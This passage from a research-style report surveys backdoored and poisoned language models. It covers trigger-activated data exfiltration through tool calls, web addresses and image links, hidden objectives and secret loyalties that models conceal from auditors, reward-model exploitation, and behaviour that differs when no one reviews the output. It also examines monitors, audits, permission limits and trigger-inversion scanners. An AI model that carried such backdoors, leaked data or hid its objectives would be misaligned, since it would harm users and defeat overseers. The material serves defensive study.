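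Syros and colleagues point out that a backdoored model can beat the original on benchmarks, which would give people a reason to choose it. The smaller model did so on one benchmark of terminal tasks, scoring 35.6% against the original's 31.0%. The larger model scored below its original on both benchmarks (36.5% against 40.9%, and 47.3% against 54.3%). It appears fully recovered on only one of them, and only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded. Users care about slow runs, so a careful buyer might well have preferred the clean version.

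Before making the malicious call, these models wrote in their reasoning that they had noticed the trigger. Versions that didn't write this almost never carried out the attack on new projects. Someone reading the reasoning could therefore have caught the working versions, although Syros and colleagues cite other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

In both studies, the attacker controlled the fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who only poisons pretraining data can also make an agent run commands. The model with 4 billion weights ran them about 92% of the time when the trigger was present, even though its later training as an agent was clean. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or roughly 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment by Souly and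 colleagues. The attack sometimes worked with far less poison, but the high success rate required much more text than a few planted web pages would provide.

### How data gets out

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack that sends out a user's stored information when certain words appear together. Zhang and Pei assume that the attacker publishes a model for a particular group, such as people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and runs a server that looks like a documentation search service. The trigger is a set of words that this group already uses. When a question contains them, the model calls the tool that retrieves the user's stored profile, then sends the attacker's server what looks like a search request, with the profile encoded in the web address.

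Zhang and Pei tested two widely used products for protecting agents, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. Both checked the material that a search returned. When the attacker's server returned only relevant documentation, about 99% of it passed. This is unsurprising, because the documentation was harmless and the stolen profile had already left in the outgoing request.

The server can also use its answers to steer the conversation towards information it doesn't have yet. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns with a cooperative user would reveal about 7.8 of the 10 items in a profile. If there is only a 50% chance at each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger remains in the conversation, the estimate falls to 2.6. These rough figures come from a calculation, not from recorded conversations. The formula printed in the paper, though, gives 5 to 6.5 items for the cooperative user, depending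 on the filter.

A backdoored model can leak data without any tools. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which a model's publisher extracts a company's private fine-tuning data by querying the company's chatbot. Before release, the publisher trains the model to recite questions from its training data when it receives a special instruction. After the company fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it recite questions from the company's data.

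The researchers tested four models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, fine-tuning them on 5,000 private examples at a time. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word in realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew the questions' opening words. Models memorise some training data even without a backdoor, but the backdoor makes it much easier to retrieve. In one comparison, the same instruction recovered 39.6% of the questions from a backdoored model and 9.1% from a clean one.

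The attack relies on a common setting in several popular fine-tuning programs, which trains the model to reproduce the user's questions as well as the answers. Measuring prediction errors only on the answers would remove most of the training pressure to memorise the questions, so it is a sensible precaution for anyone fine-tuning a downloaded model on private data.

The other defences that Zhang and colleagues tried did worse. Asking the model in various wordings to recite its training data exposed some backdoored models, but not one whose special instruction was a meaningless string. Fine-tuning for longer sometimes made the leak worse. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example, reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful.

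### Removing permissions one at a time

In this example, a coding agent runs under a developer's account. It can run shell commands, reach the internet, and read and write files, including one that contains a key to the company's cloud service. The agent's model has a backdoor, and the trigger arrives in a bug report. The table shows what the triggered model could still do as the company removes more of its access.

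| Access that remains | Harm that remains |
| --- | --- |
| Files, shell and network | Send the cloud key to the attacker, delete the project, or install a program that gives the attacker direct control |
| Files and shell | Delete or alter the project, or hide the key in code that the developer later publishes |
| Files only | Delete or alter files, including a build script that someone else will run |
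| Reading files only | Put the key in a reply, which matters if the reply goes somewhere the attacker can see |
| Conversation only | Give bad advice, or suggest insecure code that the developer copies |

The company has to block the agent's network access with a control outside the agent, such as a firewall. If it only removes the agent's web-browsing tool, the model can still use a shell command to contact any server.

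The order also matters. If the company removed the shell first and left the agent with files and the network, the cloud key could leave immediately. The most dangerous thing about this agent is that it can both read a secret and contact the outside world, so taking away either ability prevents more theft than taking away the shell. Matsuoka expresses this as a set of conditions that must all hold before data can leak:

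$$S \land T \land A \land E \land R$$

For a backdoored agent to leak a secret, it must have access to the secret, the trigger must activate the backdoor, the agent must have the authority to act, there must be an exit path, and someone on the other end must be able to receive and decode the data. Breaking any one of these conditions stops the leak.

Exit paths can be hard to spot. Some chat programs automatically load any image whose web address appears in a reply. A model with no network tool could put the key in such an address, and the chat program would send the key out when it tried to load the image. In the case in the fourth row of the table, a company would need to turn off automatic image loading to prevent this leak.

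### Where the comparison fails

Weights are numbers in a file and can't open a connection by themselves. Another program has to load them, calculate an output and act on it. Matsuoka notes that a model on a machine with no network access has no means of "phoning home", whatever its training. In this respect a backdoored model is weaker than malware, which makes its own requests to the operating system. The model can use only the capabilities that the harness offers or that another program provides by accident.

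A backdoored model is also much harder to find than a compromised server. On a server, an investigator looks for an unfamiliar program, an altered system file or a process that shouldn't be running. A backdoored model runs in the same process that answers legitimate questions, and none of the code has to be malicious. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes backdooring a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons, although advanced AI agents identified the unusual edits.

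A security team can remove a malicious program from a server and leave everything else running. With a backdoored model, there may be no separate malicious part to delete, because the harmful and useful behaviours come from the same weights. The quickest way to stop the attack is therefore to stop using the model.

Every exact copy of the model also has the same backdoor. An intruder on one server has to break into the next one separately, and differences between machines slow the intruder down. If 5,000 companies run the same backdoored model, a trigger on one popular web page could activate agents at many of them on the same day. Identical copies also help defenders, because a backdoor confirmed in one copy is present in all of them.

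Attackers have less control over a triggered model than over a compromised server. As Syros and colleagues note, once the model is public, its publisher can't choose who uses it, which harness they run or what permissions they grant. A triggered model also usually has one planned action, so the attack fails if that action needs a tool the company doesn't use, whereas a human intruder could try something else.

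### When damage becomes widespread

Damage at one company is bad enough, but the shared flaw raises the possibility of many agents failing together. Matsuoka analyses what would have to be true for that to happen. The core of the model is six conditions:

$$C = I \land D \land T \land A \land W \land U$$

The malicious rule must be present ($I$) and survive unnoticed until someone needs it ($D$). The trigger must activate it ($T$). The agent must have the authority to do something serious ($A$) and be able to reach an important target ($W$). The company's efforts to contain the damage and recover must also fail ($U$). If the company has good backups, for example, the agent may delete a database without causing a lasting loss.

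These conditions describe what happens at the affected agents. To cause widespread damage, the attack also has to reach enough agents, and Matsuoka describes three routes. Many agents may already have the rule because they use the same model, so the attacker only has to broadcast the trigger. Agents with clean models may pick up the rule later, from a shared memory for example, and then receive the trigger. Or one agent may pass the attack to others through messages, like a computer worm. A backdoor in the weights of a popular model mainly suits the first route.

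A company can therefore stop all three routes by reliably breaking any one of the six core conditions. If it can't, it has to block the routes themselves, and blocking one isn't enough. Even if the company carefully checks every model before installing it, clean agents could still pick up a malicious rule from shared memory. Agents could also still infect each other if the company only keeps triggers out of incoming email. Blocking both broadcast triggers and messages between agents would cover all three routes.

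Matsuoka uses a small example to show why the worm route is easy to underestimate. In it, a company has networked agents, which often exchange messages, and more isolated agents, which only use some of the files the networked agents produce. The table gives the average number of new agents that each compromised agent infects before someone removes it.

| Source of infection | New networked agents | New isolated agents |
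| --- | --- | --- |
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within each group the attack would die out, because each compromised agent infects fewer than one other agent of its own kind. But the groups also infect each other. If $a$ and $d$ are the rates within the groups and $b$ and $c$ are the rates between them, and both $a$ and $d$ are below 1, the attack keeps growing when

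$$bc > (1-a)(1-d)$$

Here $0.40 \times 0.55 = 0.22$, while $0.25 \times 0.55 = 0.1375$, so the attack grows. The number of new infections eventually increases by about 9% with each round. In Matsuoka's controlled version, with restricted messages and faster removal, that number shrinks by about 62% each round. Matsuoka invented all these rates for illustration, so they don't estimate how fast a real attack would spread. But the example shows that a company can't judge the risk by looking at each group of agents separately.

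Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence and found no incident that went through the whole chain, though researchers or attackers have demonstrated many of its parts. Matsuoka rightly argues that this makes the combined attack credible but doesn't show how likely it is. A backdoor's success rate in the laboratory doesn't indicate how often its trigger would reach an agent with access to something important, or whether the company's recovery plan would then fail.

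### Limits that work without finding the backdoor

Since all the conditions have to hold, a company can reduce the harm without knowing whether its model has a backdoor. The first step is least privilege, or giving the agent only the access its current task needs. A coding agent could work in a separate account with a copy of one project, no cloud key and no general internet access. If a triggered model deletes that copy, the company loses some work and starts again from a clean copy.

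The harness or operating system has to enforce these limits. Telling the model not to open a certain folder is useless here, because the backdoor changes whether the model follows instructions. The agent also must not be able to reconfigure the program that enforces the limits.

An agent's job can require actions that are dangerous in the wrong circumstances, so a company can also check each tool call before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this in two stages. A small classifier with 66 million weights labels each call as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. It sends each critical call to a larger language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call.

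In a test on 10,007 shell commands, the monitor's classifier alone caught every malicious upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls, which would make an agent exhausting to use. Adding a second model with 2 billion weights reduced the false alarms to 1.73% and still caught every upload. The average delay was 520 milliseconds per call. At these rates, a coding task with 100 tool calls would take 52 seconds longer and trigger one or two false alarms.

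The delay would probably be shorter in practice. The published rates imply that about a third of the test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the slower second stage. In ordinary work almost every call is legitimate, so only about 16% would reach the second stage, and the average delay would be closer to 200 milliseconds. Using a larger commercial model as the judge cut false alarms to 0.67% but took almost two seconds per call on the test set.

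The perfect detection rate came from an easy test. All the malicious calls contained the same upload command, placed in different conversations. It is encouraging that the classifier caught a command it hadn't seen in training, but uploading credentials to an unknown address is obviously suspicious. The test doesn't show whether the monitor would catch a request like Back-Reveal's, which looks like a documentation search.

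For attacks of that kind, separating secrets from outbound access is more promising. The harness could prevent any session that has read private data from contacting an outside server without a person's approval. Zhang and Pei recommend a similar separation, along with a list of approved servers, limits on how much data a tool can send, and checks for long coded strings in web addresses. They didn't test any of these measures, so we can't tell from their work how many useful requests the measures would block. The separation would be particularly inconvenient for a company whose agents need to search the web using customer details.

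Some protections against prompt injection have one model plan the work from the user's request alone, so that text from emails or web pages can't change the plan. This assumes that the planning model has not been compromised. If it has a backdoor triggered by a date or by the topic of the user's request, the plan could be malicious, and the system would have to check the planned actions as well.

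After an attack, logs may be the only way to find out what it did. The harness should record each tool call, its result and the exact model file in use, and send the record to a machine where the agent can't change it. The SilentCall models never mentioned their uploads, so a reviewer would have found every upload in a record of the commands but none in a record of the conversation alone.

Backups need the same independence, because a triggered agent can destroy both the database and its backups if its account can delete them. Keeping a copy that the agent's credentials can't alter prevents a local deletion from becoming permanent. This copy doesn't undo data theft, and the company still has to deal with its agents' memory and credentials before reconnecting the agents.

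### What these limits miss

All these measures control actions, so they do little when the harm is in the work the agent is supposed to produce. If a triggered coding agent writes a security flaw into its code, the tool call is an ordinary file edit, made in response to a real request and inside a folder the agent may change. The models in *Poison with Style*, which wrote vulnerable code when the formatting matched the trigger, would have needed no extra permission.

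A flaw can also be an omission. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examined three coding agents that improve themselves by trying changes and keeping those that score well on a benchmark. The attack poisons the benchmark so that the agent evolves to write vulnerable code in later, unrelated work. One of the five flaws in the experiments was a missing check on whether a user had permission to see something. Such code contains no suspicious command, and it will usually pass tests that only confirm the program works for authorized users.

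The sensible response is to review an agent's code as carefully as code from an unknown outside contributor, and to test that the program refuses to do what it shouldn't. That uses some of the time the agent was meant to save. The review is also only as good as the reviewers, who already miss many flaws that people introduce by accident.

Bad advice is even harder to detect, because there may be no test for it. A backdoored model could recommend a particular supplier whenever a certain kind of contract comes up, or leave one risk out of a summary for a manager. The model needs no tools for this, because the person who follows the advice takes the harmful action with their own authority. The company could ask a second, unrelated model the same question and compare the answers. But models without backdoors often disagree on matters of judgement, so a difference would be weak evidence of a backdoor,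 and someone would still have to work out which answer was right.

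## Why testing a model's behaviour cannot rule out a backdoor

A company that tests a model's behaviour before connecting it to anything can miss a backdoor, even with a large number of prompts, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never include it in a prompt. This kind of testing works for ordinary faults because they turn up at some steady rate in ordinary use.

### What a good test score covers

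Benchmarks are sets of tasks that resemble the work people want from a model, such as fixing bugs or answering exam questions. If none of the tasks contains the trigger, a good score gives no information about whether the model has a backdoor.

Suppose the trigger occurs in a share $q$ of ordinary requests. The chance that $n$ random requests all lack it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If the trigger occurs in one request in a million, a test of 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it. The tester would need about 3 million requests for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Yet a company whose agent handles 20,000 requests a day would encounter the same trigger about every 50 days on average. An attacker who plans to send the trigger personally can also choose one that never occurs in ordinary requests, so no number of ordinary test requests would include it.

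### The size of the search

A tester could instead try every possible trigger. A fairly small language-model vocabulary contains 32,000 tokens, so the number of five-token sequences is

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about a billion years. Many vocabularies are larger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports 151,665 tokens for a small Qwen model, and a vocabulary of that size makes the search about 2,400 times longer. A million tests a second is also very optimistic, because the model has to write enough of each answer for the tester to judge it.

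However, Microsoft's researchers found that part of a trigger is often enough, whereas the calculation assumes that only the exact phrase works. If three particular tokens out of the five were enough, the search would cover about $3.3 \times 10^{13}$ sequences and take just over a year at the same speed. If two were enough, it would take 17 minutes.

How closely a conversation must match a backdoor's trigger depends on how the attacker trained the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user's extreme views would benefit one particular politician. One version also did this in 22% of conversations that resembled the trigger conditions without meeting them. Another version of the same size, trained on different data, did so in only 1.5%. A tester who gets close to the trigger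 may therefore see odd behaviour, but can't rely on seeing it.

### Triggers without a fixed wording

If the trigger is a topic or a situation, the tester has no list of phrases to work through. Testers are more likely to find such a backdoor by accident, because many different wordings will activate it, but the condition can still be very specific. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built one model that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter but not to the topic alone. Another gave politically slanted answers only when the user both claimed a connection with the federal government and asked for a policy position, so testing each condition separately wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

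The trigger can even be the model's apparent role. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write vulnerable code when its prompt suggested that it was one of several agents working together. When the prompt described a single agent, none of the 108 answers in each test contained a vulnerability, even if the prompt was full of multi-agent jargon. When the prompt described several agents, nearly every answer was vulnerable, including 105 of 108 when it included a promise that a human would review the code. The backdoor also worked in 97.6% of cases when the prompt used kinds of multi-agent description that the researchers had kept out of training.

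Many coding benchmarks give one task to one model, so they would miss this backdoor. But Wang and Mannby only described the other agents in the prompt and didn't test whether the backdoor would activate in a real multi-agent system.

In speech models, the trigger can be a person's voice, which would not show up in an accurate transcript. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, backdoored two transcription models so that they wrote an attacker's sentence whenever the actor Judi Dench spoke. The backdoor worked on about 90% of new recordings of Dench with one model and 97% with the other, and on fewer than 2% of recordings of other people.

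The attack left some evidence in ordinary tests. On one benchmark, the first model's word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, so a buyer who compared it with the original would have had a reason to reject it. The second model's error rate rose by only about one percentage point.

A backdoor can also depend on several turns of a conversation. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the model's reasoning gets worse as the user mentions more trigger words. The model first leaves out a necessary step, later adds a false step but still reaches the right answer, and finally gets the answer wrong. A benchmark that marks only final answers would miss the earlier stages. However, the attack needs a separate program alongside the model to count the triggers, so someone inspecting the surrounding software could find it.

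Dates are much easier to test. A tester can put each of the roughly 3,650 days in a decade in the prompt. This would have immediately exposed SilentCall's backdoor, which depended only on the year. There is more to test when an attacker combines conditions. With 1,000 topics, 120 months, 50 sets of tools and 20 languages, there are 120 million combinations. If each needed a one-minute agent run, 1,000 copies of the agent running in parallel would take about 83 days.

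Testing the combinations of conditions on a list is expensive but possible. The main obstacle is that the list has to contain the attacker's condition, and few testers would think of including Judi Dench's voice.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in certain settings, no efficient test can find every backdoor. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proofs concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

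In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm secretly wants to sell applicants a way to get approved by slightly changing their details, such as the last digits of the amount they request. It can build this backdoor with a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for making signatures and a public key for checking them.

The firm adds a signature check to the honest model. The check treats most of the application as a message and a few inconspicuous digits as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the backdoored model approves the loan. Otherwise it gives the honest model's answer.

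The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that the two models treat differently. The proof therefore shows that no efficient tester can find one, however it chooses its questions. The proof holds for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). If the bank can read the model's internals, it might recognise the added signature check, but it still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

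Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two much simpler kinds of model. Here the tester can see all the weights and training data and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. Both kinds have one hidden layer, whose weights are random, and training adjusts only the output. One of them computes

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

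where $x$ is the input as a list of numbers, the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random, and the $w_i$ come from training. The result is plus or minus, which could mean approve or refuse.

The attacker runs the training honestly but rigs the random numbers to hide a secret key. Adding the key to $x$ shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Each cosine then changes sign, so the sum does too, and the decision flips. Telling the rigged numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice (a regular grid of points), which the proof assumes is infeasible.

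| What the tester can see | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of cosines with random weights | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | One hidden layer of ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) with random weights | Sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern in a few of many variables, is hard |

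A dishonest provider of a hosted chatbot could put the signature check in ordinary code in front of the model. The query-only result implies that customers would have no practical way to find the check by asking the chatbot questions.

The stronger result is much less informative about downloaded language models. It covers models that keep their random first layer, whereas developers train all the layers of a language model through a very large number of small adjustments. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor could be made to survive further training. Khilar describes later proofs that cover some image models and a class of deeper networks, but notes that they all assume the attacker constructs the weights directly.

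Most of the language-model backdoors described so far came from training on poisoned examples, which gives an attacker much less control. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that poisoning can't install a check of this kind if the check is hard to learn, because the model has to learn it from the examples. An attacker who edits the weights directly avoids that problem. But the edited backdoors in Microsoft's demonstration came with no proof that they would stay hidden, and AI agents spotted the edits.

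### Why no detector works against every attack

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) found a different limit on detection without using cryptography. In their setup, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces some of a model's training data. A detector then uses the trained model and some clean data to judge whether the data was replaced. Random guessing would be wrong half the time.

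If the data can take infinitely many values, for every detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing. This is true even if the detector has access to the training data and the exact distribution of clean data, which is far more information than a company has about a model it has downloaded.

For example, suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a trillion possible values, and the attacker draws poisoned ones from a secret set of a billion of those values. The two sources are very different, but 1,000 examples from either will almost certainly contain no repeats. In both cases, the detector receives 1,000 different values and cannot identify which ones belong to the secret set.

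For a large but finite number of possible values $|\mathcal{X}|$, the number of training examples $N$ must be at least about

$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate the detector must guarantee and $\beta$ is how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. In the example $\beta$ is 0.001, so a guaranteed error rate of 10% would require at least 40,000 examples. For MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, Pichler and colleagues calculate that the same guarantee would take at least $10^{942}$ images.

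These enormous numbers come from requiring one detector to handle every possible attack, including attacks whose poisoned examples have no pattern. A useful backdoor needs a pattern that the model can learn and a behaviour that benefits the attacker, and a detector can look for signs of either. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific cases. Their result means a detector has to assume something about the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

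They also criticise researchers for testing detectors almost entirely on backdoored models, without reporting how often the detectors flag clean ones. That weakness matters in the auditing experiments too.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, for example by recommending films for no good reason, and to hide why it did so. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

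This is evidence that people can find something hidden in a model without knowing in advance what it is. But most companies that download a model don't get its training data. The objective also affected many ordinary answers, so the teams had clues that a backdoor with a rare trigger wouldn't have given them.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model, built later from Llama 3.3 and trained to resist questioning. It almost never revealed its objective, even when the automated questioner already had that information. However, the researchers found a signal inside the model that became active when the model exploited the scoring flaws. They didn't repeat the exercise with human teams, so they don't know whether the signal would have led anyone to the objective.

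AI auditors make it possible to repeat such exercises many times. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many different texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models to audit, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

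In one AuditBench behaviour that is close to a backdoor, the model gives only positive feedback if the user is an Anthropic researcher. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model's output can therefore reveal its trigger, although this tool was much less useful on the hardest group.

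These success rates are hard to apply to a real inspection. The auditor knew that each model had something to find, and some of the behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary answers. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a current frontier model would probably do better.

Lamerton and Roger tested auditing methods on a more realistic target, models with a secret loyalty to a politician. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions for activating it. The researchers tried five ways of questioning the models, with different amounts of inside information. Without the politician's name, every method failed every time, even when the prompts drew on knowledge of the activating conditions. With the name, the best success rate was 17% (5 of 30 attempts).

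Petri, an automated auditor, did no better without the name. When Lamerton and Roger gave it both the name and the conditions, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three main models. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of audits before any loyalty training, so a suspicious answer was poor evidence of that training.

Wang and Mannby found the same problem when they showed an AI auditor 36 unlabelled outputs at a time from their multi-agent backdoor. The auditor concluded that the model had a hidden policy in all 10 runs with the backdoored model, but also in 9 of 10 runs with a clean one. It did much better when asked for the trigger, correctly naming the multi-agent setting in 9 of 10 runs with the backdoored model and never for the clean one. However, the outputs already included triggered examples, which a real tester would first have to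 obtain. Wang and Mannby recommend giving a model the same tasks in single-agent and multi-agent settings and comparing the results. This takes little effort and is sensible if the tester thinks of the right setting.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly helped its AI auditor by providing ten examples of a medical model's biased answers. The auditor's success still varied a lot, and was highest for racial bias and lowest for age bias. It did better with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor that depends on such mentions will struggle when a model's written reasoning leaves out the bias.

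A tester who can fine-tune the model may be able to detect a backdoor by how quickly the model learns the suspected behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five models that misbehaved when their instructions said that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from clean ones. The researchers then trained a small share of each model's weights on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without the trigger. The backdoored models picked up the behaviour faster than the clean ones.

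The method also worked on a released Qwen model that sometimes produces false claims of having run code. Training 5% of the adapter's weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. For two behaviours that the model isn't known to have, the figure was zero.

The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, but does have to guess roughly what the backdoor does. On seven AuditBench models, examples of related behaviour were enough. Kane and colleagues didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit. Their experiments covered behaviours such as flattery and missing warnings, and the method might work less well on a backdoor that makes an agent upload a password file.

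## Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can try to work out the trigger from them, a technique called trigger inversion. A recovered trigger is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than an odd answer, because anyone can add it to a prompt and see whether the model misbehaves.

### From images to text

Trigger reconstruction comes from work on image classifiers. Suppose a model sorts photographs of road signs into ten types, and an attacker has trained it to label any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. For each of the ten labels, Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every photograph. For most labels, the patch has to cover a large part of the picture. For the speed limit label, a patch the size of the sticker is enough, which suggests a backdoor.

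*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) minimises the changes to individual pixels, where earlier methods minimised the size of a patch. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) uses an image generator to propose triggers and reports accuracy up to 7.1% higher than that of other methods on a standard benchmark.

These searches are manageable partly because there are few labels to try and partly because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. A computer can therefore calculate which way to adjust each pixel to bring the model closer to a chosen label, then repeat the process.

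Neither advantage carries over to language models. The attacker's output could be any text, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ seven-token outputs. Tokens are also discrete, so the search can't move gradually from one to the next. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapted four search methods to look for the trigger and the output together in a backdoored Llama 2 model. After 1,000 rounds, all four had settled at an error of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and output.

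A search can also find words that produce the target output without being triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes any model towards classifying a review as positive. A search for a backdoor that produces positive ratings would have to exclude such words.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a search for a trigger works when the defender already knows what bad behaviour to look for. The study used about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Gradient-based searches, which use the same kind of calculation as for pixels, never recovered a trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, text that gets a model to ignore its safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

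Trying tokens one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 tokens on each model, using about 150 prompts per token, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. However, the researchers made the search easier by adding the trigger to the list themselves and putting every candidate where the trigger had been during training. The search still takes about 3.6 million answers per model, and trying every pair of those tokens would take 24,000 times as many.

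A high rank could also be meaningless. In one test on a Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour. In another test, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens worked better.

### BAIT

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues built, looks for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. It works because a model that learns from poisoned examples to respond to a trigger with a certain sentence also learns which word follows which within that sentence. Given the first word, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

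BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer. Most first words lead to a different continuation for each prompt, so if the model continues with the same words for every prompt, BAIT treats those words as output that an attacker may have planted. It then calculates a Q-score, the average probability the model gives to the words in that continuation, and flags the model if the score is above 0.9.

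With only 20 prompts, the estimated probabilities can be misleading. In one of the researchers' models, the attacker's sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. A scanner that always took the most likely word produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, which had a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. When several words are plausible, BAIT therefore also checks the probabilities of the words that could follow each one. The most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but after "We have" the word "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

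Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five adapted trigger-inversion methods on 122 open-weight models. They measured how often each method scored a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. BAIT averaged 0.98, and the other methods 0.61. BAIT needs only a model's next-word probabilities, so it can scan some hosted models. After the researchers backdoored three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the planted outputs exactly.

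BAIT's scanning time grows with the model's vocabulary, from about 290 seconds on a Llama 2 model with 32,000 tokens to about 2,400 seconds on a Gemma model with 256,000. More seriously, BAIT works only if the attacker's output is roughly the same every time, so it has no single sentence to find when a backdoor writes a different security flaw into each program.

### How Microsoft's scanner collects candidates

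Microsoft's scanner takes candidate triggers from text that the model has memorised instead of trying the whole vocabulary. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the four steps, which require no further training and no knowledge of the trigger.

The first step gets the model to repeat its training data. A chat model's template puts a marker before each user message. The scanner gives the model the template up to and including this marker, and the model then writes a message of its own, which often resembles those in its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, using some settings that always favour likely words and others that allow more variety.

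In tests with a fixed trigger phrase, the phrase appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the outputs of 12 Phi-4-mini models matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones. They conclude that backdoored models memorise poisoned data especially well. But half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so we would expect a rate near 50% if the model reproduced a fair sample of them. The poisoned examples also all began with the same phrase and had the same answer, which would make them easier to match.

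The second step looks for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. The scanner removes duplicates and standard text such as system prompts, then groups the remaining outputs by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then takes only the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens for the next step.

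### Scoring the candidates

The third step puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. For a candidate $c$ and a set of prompts $Q$, the combined loss is

$$L(c) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(c,q) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(c,q) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(c,q)\Big]$$

A low loss makes the candidate more suspicious. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ determine how much each of the three terms counts.

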